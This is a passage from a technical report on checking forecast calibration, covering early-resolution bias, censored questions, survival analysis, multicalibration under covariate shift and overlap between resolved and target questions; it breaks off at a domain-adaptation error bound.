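If we add 1,000 older ten-year questions that are already due and that the predictor also put at 30%, 300 of which came true, the pooled record has 401 yeses among 1,101 resolved questions, or 36%. The predictor seems to have been six percentage points too low, even though 30% was the right probability for every question.

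The error is larger in a young record, where few questions are due. With only 100 older questions instead of 1,000, the record would have 131 yeses out of 201, or 65%. The bias can also hide a fault in the predictor. If it had said 36% for all of these questions, its forecasts would have been too high, but they would have looked almost perfectly calibrated in the pooled record of 1,101.

Counting the open questions as noes causes the opposite error, because some of them will still resolve yes. In the example, this would give 401 out of 2,000, or 20%. Advertisers have the same problem on a shorter timescale, since a user may click on an advertisement a minute, an hour or a day after seeing it. Treating every advertisement as unclicked until a click arrives underestimates the click rate, as Ktena, Myana and colleagues at Twitter point out in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training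 with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019).

Some questions can resolve early only as a no. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. The question could resolve as no at any time, but as yes only in 2026. A record with many questions about whether something will last would therefore contain too many noes.

### Why weighting by features does not help

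Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether a value is missing. *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (Nabi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022) reviews the standard categories. Values are missing completely at random if nothing about the case affects whether they are missing, as when an analyst pays to resolve a random sample of questions. They are missing at random if whether they are missing depends only on observed data, and missing not at random if it depends on the missing values themselves.

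Early resolution belongs in the last category. Among the 1,000 questions that are three years old, 300 will eventually turn out to be yeses, and 101 of those have resolved. So

P(R = 1 | x, Y = 1) = 101/300 ≈ 0.34, but P(R = 1 | x, Y = 0) = 0.

Weighting by features changes how much each resolved question counts. It cannot help here because all 101 resolved questions are yeses, so the share of yeses is 100% under any weighting.

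Leaving the due date out of the features does not solve the problem either. The analyst would then treat all 2,000 ten-year questions as alike and give them the same weight whatever their answers. But 67% of the eventual yeses have resolved (401 out of 600), compared with 50% of the eventual noes (700 out of 1,400), so the estimate stays at 36%.

Nabi and colleagues give a formula that shows what information is missing. In the present symbols, it is

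P(Y = y | x) = P(Y = y, R = 1 | x) / P(R = 1 | x, Y = y).

For a yes, the numerator is 0.101, and dividing by 0.34 gives the correct 30%. But the analyst does not know the 0.34, because it depends on how many of the open questions will eventually resolve yes. For a no, the formula gives zero divided by zero.

A value is called self-censoring if it affects whether it is itself missing. *Design-Based Causal Inference with Missing Outcomes* (2023) gives a close parallel from medicine. If a study follows patients for two years, any survival time longer than that is always missing. Nabi, Bhattacharya and colleagues note in *Response to Discussions of "Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models"* (2025) that independence assumptions alone never recover the full distribution from self-censored data. Extra assumptions or measurements sometimes can. For forecasting questions, the most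 useful extra measurement is the date each event happened.

### The size of the bias in real records

Lehmann (2025) named the effect in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* and demonstrated it with a simulated perfect forecaster. The simulation had 100,000 independent events, each with its own probability distribution over dates and a randomly chosen deadline. The forecaster always gave the true probability that the event would happen by its deadline. Lehmann measured calibration at ten points in time. At the first nine, events happened more often than the forecasts implied. The calibration curve lay on the diagonal only at the last point, when every deadline had passed.

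Lehmann also collected 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus in August 2024. Only 35 of the questions had due dates after the collection date, including one on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the frequency of yeses, given the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. All 35 events had happened, so including them could only raise the frequency, but the increase is large for 1.7% of the questions. Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record, so the risk is mainly to people who analyse the raw data.

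The bias is most misleading when none of the forecasts are due yet. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published probabilities of earthquakes in California over the next thirty years. In 2019 earthquakes of magnitude up to 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, where the survey had put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 at less than 10%. Lehmann notes that checking the forecasts against the earthquakes so far makes the probabilities look too low. This is because areas that have had no large earthquake can't be counted as noes until 2038.

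Questions that ask for a date show the same pattern. Metaculus once had 41 questions about when various developments in AI would happen, of which seven had resolved. Six of the seven had resolved earlier than forecasters expected, and five of those resolved before the date by which forecasters had given the event a 25% chance. Any development that was going to take longer than expected was probably still among the 34 open questions, so the early resolutions don't show that AI was progressing faster than forecasters thought.

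In tests of language models on past questions, early resolution can also give away the answer. In a test that includes only questions with known answers, a model might be asked "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" If the model can tell the test took place before 2036, it can infer that the answer is yes without knowing anything about Sudan. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way. In a benchmark by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of questions were trivial to forecast for the same reason.

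*The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) works out which forecasts get the best Brier score on such a record. A question that is not yet due gets a score only if it resolves yes, so the best-scoring forecast for it is 100%, whatever its real probability. In the pooled example, the perfect predictor averages a Brier score of 0.236. A predictor that said 30% for the older questions and 100% for all the recent ones would get a better score, 0.191, even though its forecasts for the recent questions would be far too high. A model trained on such a record would learn to forecast this way. Kvamme and Borgan trained neural networks on simulated data with this flaw. If a network could tell the date on which observation of a case would end, it learned to treat the event as nearly certain after that date.

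### Filtering by due date

The simplest remedy is to keep a question only if its original due date has passed, whether it resolved early or on time. In the example, this removes the 101 early yeses and leaves 300 yeses out of 1,000. Kvamme and Borgan's "administrative Brier score" applies the same rule, and they prove that it gives the true probabilities the best expected score. Paleka and colleagues recommend an equivalent test for benchmarks, that every possible answer to a question must be checkable by the time of the evaluation. The 300 questions in this report's main example are all past their due dates, so the frequencies in that table do not have this bias.

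Filtering questions by the date they resolved is a common mistake. Halawi and colleagues chose questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, which included questions with much later deadlines. Such a window can also leave out yeses that should be counted. If an analyst took only the older questions that resolved in their tenth year, the sample would contain all 700 noes but only about 25 of the 300 yeses, so the frequency of yes would be about 3%. The two errors would cancel if the platform had asked the same number of similar questions every year for a decade, but growing platforms have too many recent questions for the errors to cancel.

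The filter also fails if overdue questions stay open. An event that happens is often news, so someone resolves the question quickly, but if the deadline passes without the event, the question may stay open for years. The person who wrote many of Metaculus's AI questions once promised to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, and had not done so eighteen months later. If most overdue questions should resolve no, dropping them brings back the bias the filter was meant to remove. The analyst should therefore list every due question, including those the platform has not resolved, and look up the missing answers. The analyst must also use the due date set when the forecast was made, since a platform might replace it with the actual resolution date.

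Even a correct filter severely limits the study of long horizons. A platform that is three years old has no due questions with horizons longer than three years, so all of its ten-year forecasts are excluded. The limit is tighter for language models because a fair test needs questions that resolved after the model's training data end. Paleka and colleagues show that the time between that date and the model's evaluation has been shrinking, which pushes tests towards short horizons.

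The filter can also discard strong evidence. If 400 of the 1,000 recent events had happened within three years, the forecasts of 30% would already be clearly too low, whatever happened to the other 600. An analyst who used only due questions would not learn this for another seven years.

### Asking for probabilities by year

Lehmann prefers to solve this by asking for a probability for each year. In the example, the predictor would say that each event had about a 10% chance of happening within three years, as well as a 30% chance within ten. After three years, all the three-year forecasts could be scored, and they would turn out to be calibrated, with 101 yeses out of 1,000. An event that had not happened by then would count as a no for the three-year forecast, so no question would be left out because it was still open.

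The AI questions show how much this can change a conclusion. Forecasters had given a distribution over dates for each of the 41 questions, which shows how many they expected to resolve by the time of the count. They had given five developments at least a 75% chance of happening by then, and two of the five had happened. They had given two more a chance between 50% and 75%, and one of those had happened. These results suggest that forecasters expected somewhat faster progress than occurred, the reverse of what the seven resolved questions suggested. The numbers are small, though, and one of the questions counted as open perhaps should have resolved yes.

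Metaculus supports such forecasts through questions that ask for a date and groups of yes/no questions with different deadlines. It scores each question in a group separately and does not require the probabilities to be consistent, so the analyst should check that the chance of an event by 2030 is at least as high as its chance by 2029. The analyst should also not count ten yearly forecasts about one event as ten independent tests, since a single surprise can make all of them look wrong.

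Most existing forecasts have only one deadline. Lehmann suggests that an analyst who can't wait for it could fill in the earlier years by assuming, for instance, that the yearly chance is constant. A 10% chance of an earthquake over thirty years then becomes about a 4% chance over the first eleven. This assumption is reasonable for earthquakes but much less so for a technology that needs years of development. Suppose a predictor gave each of 1,000 technologies a 30% chance of arriving within ten years, but expected only 4% to arrive in the first three. If 40 arrived in those three years, the predictor would have been exactly right. An analyst who assumed a constant yearly chance would have expected 101 and concluded that the forecasts were much too high.

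### Using survival analysis

Survival analysis estimates the time until an event, such as a death or a machine failure, when some cases, called right-censored, have not yet had the event. The standard Kaplan–Meier method divides the number of events in each period by the number of cases still under observation, and combines the results into a curve. Open questions therefore count for as long as they have been observed. If a predictor answered 1,000 questions three years ago and another 1,000 similar ones last year, both sets would contribute to the estimate for the first year, but only the older set would contribute to the estimates for the second and third.

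*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring forecasts with such data by cutting off the forecast distribution at the point where observation stopped and scoring what remains against what happened. Like the previous remedy, this requires a forecast for every date. Filling in the unseen outcomes with the predictor's own probabilities is riskier, because in the paper's experiments, scores with weights computed from the forecast sometimes ranked a worse forecast above the true one.

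An older approach gives observed cases extra weight to make up for similar cases that are no longer observed. Kvamme and Borgan show that this fails when the features reveal when observation will end. The features of forecasting questions usually do, because the analyst knows when each question was asked. A question asked three years ago cannot have ten years of follow-up today, so no finite weight can make up for the missing cases. In data on subscribers to a music streaming service, the usual weights gave a model that ignored customers whose follow-up had ended better scores at long durations than one that handled them properly. The administrative Brier score reversed the ranking.

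These methods also generally assume that, among cases with the same features, when observation ends is unrelated to when the event would happen. According to *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025), the Kaplan–Meier estimate can be biased when this is false. Question writers could easily make it false by setting short deadlines for events that seem imminent. If nobody watches for the event after the deadline, the questions still being observed in later years will mostly be about slower events, and the curve will rise too slowly.

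Survival methods also cannot estimate risk beyond the longest follow-up. *Proximal Survival Analysis for Dependent Left Truncation* (2025) treats this as a known limit, and it also applies to the scores that Jonkers and colleagues derive. With three years of data, their version of the Brier score for a ten-year horizon is zero for every forecast. Estimating later risk requires an assumption about how the risk changes. Ktena and colleagues describe a model for delayed clicks and purchases that assumes delays follow an exponential distribution, which they could check because most clicks arrive within days. Nobody can check such an assumption for years four to ten when the record is only three years old. If the yearly risk in the example stays constant, 30% of the events will happen within ten years, but if it doubles after year three, 45% will. In both cases, about 101 events happen in the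 first three years.

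## Deciding which kind of calibration to claim

After removing the bias from early resolution, an analyst can trust the frequencies in the record to describe the questions in it. Whether they also describe the target questions depends on the kind of calibration the predictor has. Marginal calibration holds on average over all the questions that got the same probability, while conditional calibration holds within every set of questions that share the same features. Conditional calibration is sure to hold when the mix of questions changes, but marginal calibration may not, and a calibration curve can only show marginal calibration.

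### Why conditional calibration survives a shift

Assume covariate shift, and suppose for now that the forecast f(x) depends only on the recorded features. Conditional calibration then means that f(x) = P(Y = 1 | x) for every x in the support of the source. Among target questions put at some probability v, the fraction that come true is

Σ q(x) · P(Y = 1 | x) / Σ q(x),

where both sums run over the values of x with f(x) = v. Every P(Y = 1 | x) in the top sum equals v, so the fraction is v whatever the weights q(x) are. The target has to stay within the support, because elsewhere the record shows nothing about whether f(x) is right.

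For the source, the formula is the same with p(x) in place of q(x). Marginal calibration guarantees only that the average with the source's weights equals v. Some individual probabilities may be above v and others below it, so changing the weights can change the average.

Many predictors use more than the recorded features. A language model's forecast, for instance, can depend on the full wording of a question, so two questions with the same x can get different forecasts. The proof still works if the analyst treats the forecast as one more feature. Covariate shift then requires that questions with the same x and forecast come true equally often in both pools.

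### The expected frequency for the 300-question example

In the record of 300 questions put at 70%, short-horizon questions came true 80% of the time and long-horizon questions 50% of the time. The target has 10% short horizons and 90% long ones, so the expected frequency is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53.

About 53% of the target questions should come true, although the predictor assigns them 70% and its record looked perfect. Its expected Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by assigning 50% every time.

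The forecast of 70% is right only if two thirds of the questions have short horizons, as in the record. For other mixes, the right forecast could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. The analyst could lower every forecast to 53%, but that would be wrong for the next target with a different mix. Forecasts of 80% for short horizons and 50% for long ones would be calibrated for any mix.

That correction is easy because the example has one feature with two values. The seven features suggested earlier, with five levels each, have 78,125 combinations, most of which would contain no resolved questions. Recording fewer features makes conditional calibration easier to establish (with none, it is just marginal calibration), but makes the covariate shift assumption less plausible.

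### Multicalibration

Multicalibration is a compromise that requires calibration within each of a large collection of groups, which may overlap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed it as a standard of fairness in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). Suppose a lender gives every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average repayment rate. The forecasts are calibrated for the community as a whole but much too low for the members who could easily repay. Calibration within smaller groups would prevent this, as long as the lender can tell from its data who belongs to each group.

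For forecasting questions, the groups might be ten topics, five ranges of time horizon, and the fifty combinations of the two, for a total of 65 groups. The requirements for different groups cannot contradict each other, because the true probabilities would satisfy all of them.

Deng, Dwork and Zhang (2023), in *HappyMap*, give a compact definition. In the present symbols, forecasts are multicalibrated if

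| E[ c(f(x), x) · (f(x) − Y) ] | ≤ α

for every weighting function c in a chosen collection. E is the average over the source and α is the tolerance. To check long-horizon questions put at 70%, let c be 1 for those questions and 0 for all others. The left side is then the gap between forecast and frequency in that group, multiplied by the group's share of the record. In the example it is 0.20 × 1/3, or about 0.067.

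Because each group's gap is multiplied by the group's share of the record, a small group can pass with a large gap. A group that makes up 2% of the record and has a gap of 30 percentage points scores only 0.006. The analyst should therefore also report the gap within each group.

### Correcting forecasts by boosting

A predictor that fails the test may still be useful, because an analyst can adjust its forecasts without knowing how it works. In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) give a general version of the usual algorithm.

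1. Split the resolved questions into a calibration set and a validation set, and start with the predictor's own forecasts.
2. On the calibration set, fit a simple model, such as a small decision tree, that predicts the error f(x) − Y from the features and the forecast. This model is called the auditor, and h(x) is its output.
3. On the validation set, average h(x) · (f(x) − Y) and divide the size of the result by the root mean square of h(x). This measures how well the auditor predicts errors on questions it was not fitted to.
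4. If the measure is no larger than α, stop. Otherwise subtract a multiple of h(x) from each forecast, move any forecast outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end, and return to step 2.

On the record of 300, the first round might lower the long-horizon forecasts, which are 20 points too high, to 50%. The second would then raise the short-horizon forecasts to 80%, leaving nothing to correct in the third. These corrections remove the whole grouping term, which ordinary recalibration could not do, and lower the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.19.

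The process must end because each correction lowers the Brier score, which cannot go below zero. If each round subtracts the multiple of h(x) that lowers the score most, the score falls by at least the square of the measure in step 3, and so by more than α². With a starting score of 0.21 and α = 0.05, the process takes at most 84 rounds.

This argument assumes the averages are exact. With limited data, later rounds start fitting noise, and Ye and Li found in simulations that stopping early matters. Dividing the data into many small cells improved calibration but could slightly worsen overall accuracy. Any claim of multicalibration applies to the corrected forecasts, so the analyst has to apply the same corrections to the target questions.

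### Why calibration on groups can transfer to an unknown target

Suppose one of the weighting functions is the density ratio, w(x) = q(x)/p(x). Since p(x) · w(x) = q(x), weighting the resolved questions by w(x) turns an average over the source into an average over the target:

E_source[ w(x) · (f(x) − Y) ] = E_target[ f(x) − Y ].

If the forecasts pass the test with this weight, their average error on the target is at most α. To cover calibration at a particular forecast v, the collection must also include a function that equals w(x) for questions whose forecast is v and 0 for all others.

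In the example, w is 0.15 for short horizons and 2.7 for long ones. The original forecasts were 10 points too low on the short-horizon two thirds of the record and 20 points too high on the long-horizon third, so the weighted error is 0.15 × (−0.067) + 2.7 × 0.067 = 0.17, which is the gap between 70% and 53%.

The analyst can correct the forecasts without knowing the numbers 0.15 and 2.7. Any density ratio that depends only on horizon is a combination of the two group weights, so forecasts calibrated on both groups stay calibrated for any mix of them. But if each group only just passes the test, the error on this target could be as large as (0.15 + 2.7)α, nearly three times the tolerance.

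Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, developed this idea for estimating averages in new populations. The usual method reweights the source to match each target, which requires estimating new weights each time. They call a predictor universally adaptable if its estimate of the average outcome in any target is nearly as accurate as the estimate from reweighting. They prove that multicalibrated predictors have this property, with an extra error that depends on α and on how well the weighting functions can approximate the true density ratio.

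Their main theorem concerns the average outcome and uses a weaker condition, often called multiaccuracy, which does not check each forecast level separately. A forecaster could satisfy it with 70% forecasts that are too high and 20% forecasts that are too low, if the errors cancel within every group. To claim calibration on target questions, an analyst therefore needs the full version, with separate weights for each forecast level.

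### Tests on mortality and voting

Kim and colleagues tested the method on two US health surveys linked to death records. They used data on 20,050 adults from one survey to estimate the fifteen-year death rate among 19,738 people in the other. The first survey had about twice the second's share of people aged 75 and over, and its death rate was 27.7%, compared with 17.6%.

| Method | Error in the estimated death rate (percentage points) |
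|---|---|
| Using the first survey's death rate unchanged | 10.10 |
| Reweighting the first survey to match the second | 2.37 |
| Random forest (a standard prediction model) | 1.11 |
| Random forest corrected for multicalibration | 0.52 |
| Random forest trained on reweighted data | 0.35 |

Most of the improvement came from using a model with the relevant features, and multicalibration then halved the remaining error. The most accurate method overall did use information about the target. Multicalibration also reduced the random forest's error in 11 of 12 demographic groups, but raised it from 0.5 to 2.2 points among people aged 75 and over.

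When a harm is rare, a forecast with a small absolute error can still have a large relative error. Among people aged 18 to 24, the corrected estimate was off by only 1.8 percentage points, but their actual death rate was 2.2%, so the relative error was nearly 80%. Similarly, the predictor described earlier that overstated a rare harm tenfold would pass a test with a tolerance of five percentage points.

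In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues used 31,319 online interviews to estimate voting rates in the 2014 midterm elections and artificially exaggerated the differences between source and target. Correcting with a linear auditor kept the error low. A decision-tree auditor worked well when a tree had generated the shift, but left considerable error when the shift followed a smooth logistic formula. The analyst can therefore work without knowing the exact target, as long as the weighting functions can express how it differs from the source.

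### Extensions since 2024

Ye and Li (2026) prove a more general transfer result. If forecasts are multicalibrated for the products of candidate density ratios and group weights, they remain approximately multicalibrated on the target, not just calibrated on average. The extra error grows with the distance between the true density ratio and the closest candidate. In their simulations with irregularly shaped groups, tree auditors reduced bias much more than linear ones. Ye and Li suggest trees as a safer default when little is known about the likely shift.

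In *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts*, Kern, Kim and Zhou (2024) apply multiaccuracy to estimates of how much a treatment changes an outcome. A guardrail that compares the odds of harm with and without releasing an answer needs a similar estimate. They also correct a model trained on a large observational dataset by auditing it on a small randomised trial. An analyst might similarly fit a correction on a large record, then audit it on a small random sample of target questions with paid-for answers. In their experiments, the method reduced bias when the population shifted, but it can be less efficient than specialised methods when the population stays the same.

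All of this assumes covariate shift. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) allows P(Y = 1 | x) to change by letting the weights depend on the outcome as well as the features. If the collection of weights includes the joint density ratio for every possible target, a multicalibrated predictor is calibrated on every target.

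Such a predictor may not exist. If questions with the same features resolve yes 50% of the time in one pool and 30% in another, no single forecast based on those features is right for both. In the extreme case where the weight is the outcome itself, the predictor would have to predict every outcome perfectly. A joint density ratio also can't be estimated for the target questions, because their outcomes are unknown. An analyst could still use the method to look for forecasts that stay calibrated across years or platforms within the record, but the target questions might differ in a way that none of those years or platforms did.

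In *Multicalibration for Modeling Censored Survival Data with Universal Adaptability*, Ye and Li (2024) adapt the method to data in which some events have not happened yet. For each of the N cases, they compute a stand-in for the outcome, which is N times the Kaplan–Meier estimate from all the cases minus N − 1 times the estimate without that case. If every outcome is known, each stand-in equals the actual outcome. The boosting algorithm can then use the stand-ins for questions that are still open.

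The method has the same limits as other survival methods. When observation ends must be unrelated to when the event happens, at least among cases in the same broad category. A three-year record also gives no evidence about ten-year forecasts.

### Choosing groups and collecting enough questions

The analyst should choose the groups before looking at the outcomes, because someone who searches the results afterwards can always find a set of questions that resolved "yes" more often than forecast. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that such a gap could come from a real fault in the predictor or just luck. A fair group can be defined by features recorded at the time of the forecast, which rules out groups like "questions that surprised everyone".

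Multicalibration does not protect against a hidden feature that separates the pools. Suppose half of the long-horizon questions in the record had close precedents and came true 70% of the time, while the other half had none and came true 30% of the time, which gives the observed 50% overall. If none of the long-horizon target questions has a precedent, the expected frequency is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 35%, not 53%. Forecasts of 80% and 50% would pass every check based on horizon and still be badly wrong on the target. Ye and Li found the same problem in their 2026 simulations. When they hid the features that defined the groups, even flexible auditors barely reduced the bias.

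Each group also needs enough resolved questions. The 95% margin of error given earlier for random samples applies to each group at each forecast level. A margin of five percentage points therefore requires about 385 questions if the frequency is near 50%, 325 if it is near 70% and 140 if it is near 10%. If a group makes up 5% of the record, getting 385 of its questions requires 7,700 resolved questions at that forecast level alone.

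Checking many groups requires even more questions per group, because about five in every 100 groups will fall outside their 95% margins by chance. For all 100 margins to hold at once with 95% confidence, each group needs about 1,200 questions instead of 385. With 10,000 groups, each needs about 2,100, so the size of the smallest group usually matters more than the number of groups.

Few long-range records come close to these numbers. Grilo found 57 Metaculus questions with scores from three years before resolution and 8 with scores from five years before. Even without any division by topic or forecast level, the margin on the average error could be as wide as 13 points for the 57 questions and 35 points for the 8. A group with no resolved questions has a share of zero in the record, so it passes the multicalibration test whatever probabilities the predictor assigns to its questions.

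## Checking whether the resolved questions cover the target

Before claiming anything about the target questions, the analyst has to find out which of them belong to groups with no resolved questions. The membership classifier that compared the two lists can help. Its c-statistic describes the lists as a whole, but the classifier also estimates the probability that each question comes from the resolved list. The target questions with the lowest estimates are those with few or no similar resolved questions.

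### The overlap check

Suppose the analyst mixes the two lists, giving each half of the total weight. Let e(x) be the chance that a question with features x, drawn from this mixture, is a resolved one. Then

e(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)) = 1 / (1 + w(x)).

Here e(x) is the probability that a question with features x comes from the resolved list rather than the target list. If e(x) is 0.5, questions with those features are equally common in both lists. If it is 0.05, they are 19 times as common in the target list, and if it is zero, the resolved list has no such questions. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020) use this relationship to estimate density ratios from a classifier in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*.

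The check takes four steps.

1. Train the classifier on part of both lists and estimate e(x) for the target questions in the rest. Repeat with different parts until every target question has an estimate.
2. Sort the target questions by e(x) and read the ones at the bottom. A good average can hide a small group with no counterparts.
3. For each question near the bottom, look up the most similar resolved questions and judge whether they really are similar.
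4. Choose a minimum value for e(x). Target questions at or above it form the covered part, and the rest form the uncovered part.

Suppose the analyst with the record of 300 receives a new list of 1,000 target questions. The predictor has again put all of them at 70%, but 400 have a horizon of forty years.

| Horizon | Share of the record, p(x) | Share of the new target, q(x) | e(x) | Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
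| Short | 67% | 10% | 0.87 | Covered |
| Long | 33% | 50% | 0.40 | Covered |
| Forty years | 0% | 40% | 0 | Uncovered |

Under covariate shift, about 330 of the 600 covered questions (55%) should come true, so the predictor's forecasts for them are 15 points too high. The 55% estimate applies only to the covered questions, not the whole list. As D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, dropping cases that lack overlap generally changes what is being estimated. Anyone who reports the 55% should therefore also report that it leaves out 40% of the target.

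The minimum in step 4 is a matter of judgement. A low minimum keeps more of the target, but it lets a few resolved questions stand in for many target questions, which makes the weighted estimates unstable. No maximum is needed, because a resolved question unlike any target question is irrelevant. In the medical and social research that D'Amour and colleagues study, an analyst usually compares two groups in both directions, so e(x) has to stay away from both 0 and 1.

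Step 3 is necessary because a classifier can overestimate e(x). For example, a decision tree whose last split separates horizons above nine months from those below will give a forty-year question the same e(x) as a one-year question.

We can also test, without a classifier, whether a target question lies inside the convex hull of the resolved ones, meaning that its features are a weighted average of theirs. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) attributes this test to King and Zeng. A question outside the hull requires extrapolation, so a question with a forty-year horizon fails if the longest horizon in the record is one year. But a question can pass without having close counterparts in the record. If the record had only horizons of one week and ten years, a three-year question would be inside the hull. With many features, the test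 is too strict, because almost every question falls outside the hull.

### Thin overlap and structural absence

A low e(x) can mean either that questions of some kind are rare in the record or that they could never have entered it. More data fixes the problem only in the first case.

The price of thin overlap is easy to calculate. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) analyses a method that uses weighted past cases to set prediction intervals. With m resolved cases, the error in the method's coverage scales as

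√((1 + χ²) / m), where 1 + χ² = Σ q(x)² / p(x),

and no method of the same general type can do better on every problem. If the two pools have the same mix of questions, χ² is zero. For the original target in the 300-question example, 1 + χ² is about 2.4, so the analyst needs about 2.4 times as many resolved questions as without a shift. If some kind of question makes up 40% of the target but only 1% of the record, the factor is about 16. At 0.1% of the record it is about 160, and it grows without limit as the share approaches zero. At exactly zero, no value of m is large enough.

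The analyst cannot tell from the counts alone which problem they have. If none of 300 resolved questions is of a certain kind, that kind could still make up as much as 1% of the questions the same process would produce (the 95% upper confidence limit). The analyst has to ask how a question gets into the record and whether one of this kind ever could. An obscure topic that nobody happened to ask about is probably a case of thin overlap, and another few thousand questions may include some on it. But on a three-year-old platform, no ten-year question can have come due, so collecting more questions from the same three years will not help.

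Questions with long horizons resolve only as time passes, so that platform's record will first include ten-year questions in seven years and forty-year questions in thirty-seven.

### Two worlds with the same record

No method can work out how the predictor does on uncovered questions. To prove this, let U be the set of feature values that occur in the target but have no chance of occurring in the record, and consider two possible worlds.

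- In world A, every question in U resolves yes.
- In world B, every question in U resolves no.

Outside U, the chance of a yes given the features is the same in both worlds. The argument then goes as follows.

1. No resolved question lies in U, so any possible record is exactly as probable in world A as in world B.
2. The list of target questions, with their features and the predictor's forecasts but without answers, is also the same in both worlds.
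3. A method that uses only the record and this list therefore receives the same inputs with the same probabilities, and reaches the same conclusions with the same probabilities. This is true of any method, including one that uses random numbers or a very large model.
4. Suppose the method estimates that a fraction a of the questions in U will resolve yes. Its error is 1 − a in world A and a in world B. The two errors add up to 1, so in at least one world the estimate is off by 50 percentage points or more.

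In the example, the predictor's 70% on the forty-year questions is 30 points too low in world A and 70 points too high in world B. Covariate shift holds in both worlds, since each has a single rule linking features to outcomes, so the assumption does not help.

Both worlds are absurd, since nobody thinks that all forty-year questions about chemicals will resolve yes, or that none will. We know this from background knowledge about chemicals, not from the record, and the analyst can use that knowledge if they state it as an assumption. The argument also works with moderate worlds. If 70% of the uncovered questions resolve yes in one world and 30% in the other, the predictor is perfectly calibrated in the first and 40 points too high in the second, but the record is the same in both.

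A good record on resolved questions can reasonably raise confidence about U, but this relies on a belief that skill on one kind of question tends to go with skill on another. Given that belief, a predictor that does well on elections, court rulings and prices seems more likely to do well on chemicals than one that fails at all of them, because its record rules out worlds in which it is bad at everything. Even so, if two worlds agree on every resolved question, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged by the record.

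A record can also cover each feature of the target questions but not the combinations in which those features occur. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives a geometric example that adapts easily to forecasting. Suppose half the questions in a record are short-horizon questions about politics, which all came true, and half are long-horizon questions about technology, none of which did. The target is half long-horizon questions about politics and half short-horizon questions about technology. An analyst who compared one feature at a time would find both horizons and both topics in the record in the right proportions. But the rules "political questions come true" and "short-horizon questions come true" both fit the record perfectly, and they predict opposite outcomes for every target question.

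### Choosing the features

Whether a question counts as covered depends on which features the analyst records. An analyst who ignored horizon in the 300-question example would find perfect overlap, but the covariate shift assumption would fail by 17 points (70% versus 53%). Johansson and colleagues explain more generally that when a coarse feature combines several kinds of question, the chance of a yes is an average over those kinds, and the two pools weight them differently.

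Adding features makes covariate shift more believable, but it also makes the pools easier to tell apart. D'Amour and colleagues show how quickly this happens, using a strict overlap condition that requires e(x) to lie between η and 1 − η for every case, for some fixed η above zero. If the condition holds, no classifier can identify a case's pool correctly more than 1 − η of the time. When only the target questions need counterparts, a similar argument gives a limit of about 1 − η/2. So if a classifier is right 98% of the time when the two pools are weighted equally, some target questions must have an e(x) of about 0.04 or less.

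Many small differences can together let a classifier separate the target questions from the resolved ones almost perfectly. Suppose every feature is a yes/no property that 55% of target questions and 45% of resolved questions have, and that the features are independent. With seven features, the best classifier correctly identifies which list a question came from 61% of the time. With 100 it is right 84% of the time, and with 500 about 99%. An analyst who describes each question with a text embedding (a list of numbers that a language model computes from the wording) will often have more than 500 features.

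D'Amour and colleagues also prove that strict overlap limits how far the feature averages can differ between pools. For uncorrelated features and pools of equal weight, strict overlap with η = 0.1 allows an average difference of about 1 standard deviation with seven features, 0.27 with 100 and 0.12 with 500. The difference in the example is 0.2 standard deviations per feature, so strict overlap with η = 0.1 is impossible with 500 features. Strongly correlated features are less of a problem, since each adds little information beyond the others. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) likewise describes near-equal averages as a strong requirement for observational studies with many features.

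With this many features, discarding the uncovered questions would leave too few. The share of cases with e(x) between η and 1 − η is at most the best classifier's error rate divided by η. In the example with 500 features and η = 0.1, at most about 12% of the questions would remain.

D'Amour and colleagues therefore suggest changing the features and keeping the cases. An analyst can drop a feature that separates the pools but has no bearing on the outcome once the other features are known. The number of public forecasters might be such a feature if the predictor never saw the public forecasts. An analyst can also replace many features with a single summary, called a prognostic score, that contains everything in them relevant to the outcome. If horizon, topic and wording affected the outcome only through an expert's rating of how closely known cases resemble the question, then only the ratings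 would need to overlap, and the forty-year chemical question might have plenty of counterparts.

The claim that a feature has no bearing on the outcome applies to both the resolved and the target questions, but the record can support it only for the part of the target that the resolved questions cover. Horizon, for example, could be irrelevant to calibration between one month and one year but matter a great deal at forty years. As a compromise, the analyst can run the overlap check twice, once with a short list of features that almost certainly matter and once with every feature that plausibly could. Claims are safest for target questions that are covered both times. For those covered only with the short list, the analyst should name the features left out and explain why they should not matter.

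### Bounding the error on the target

Researchers in machine learning have tried to get guarantees without requiring overlap, under the name domain adaptation. The best-known result is from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers that answer yes or no, and it compares a classifier h with all the others in some chosen class H, such as all rules that apply a cutoff to a single feature. Apart from sampling error,

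target error ≤ source error + d/2 + λ.

- The source error and target error are the shares of resolved and target questions that h gets wrong.
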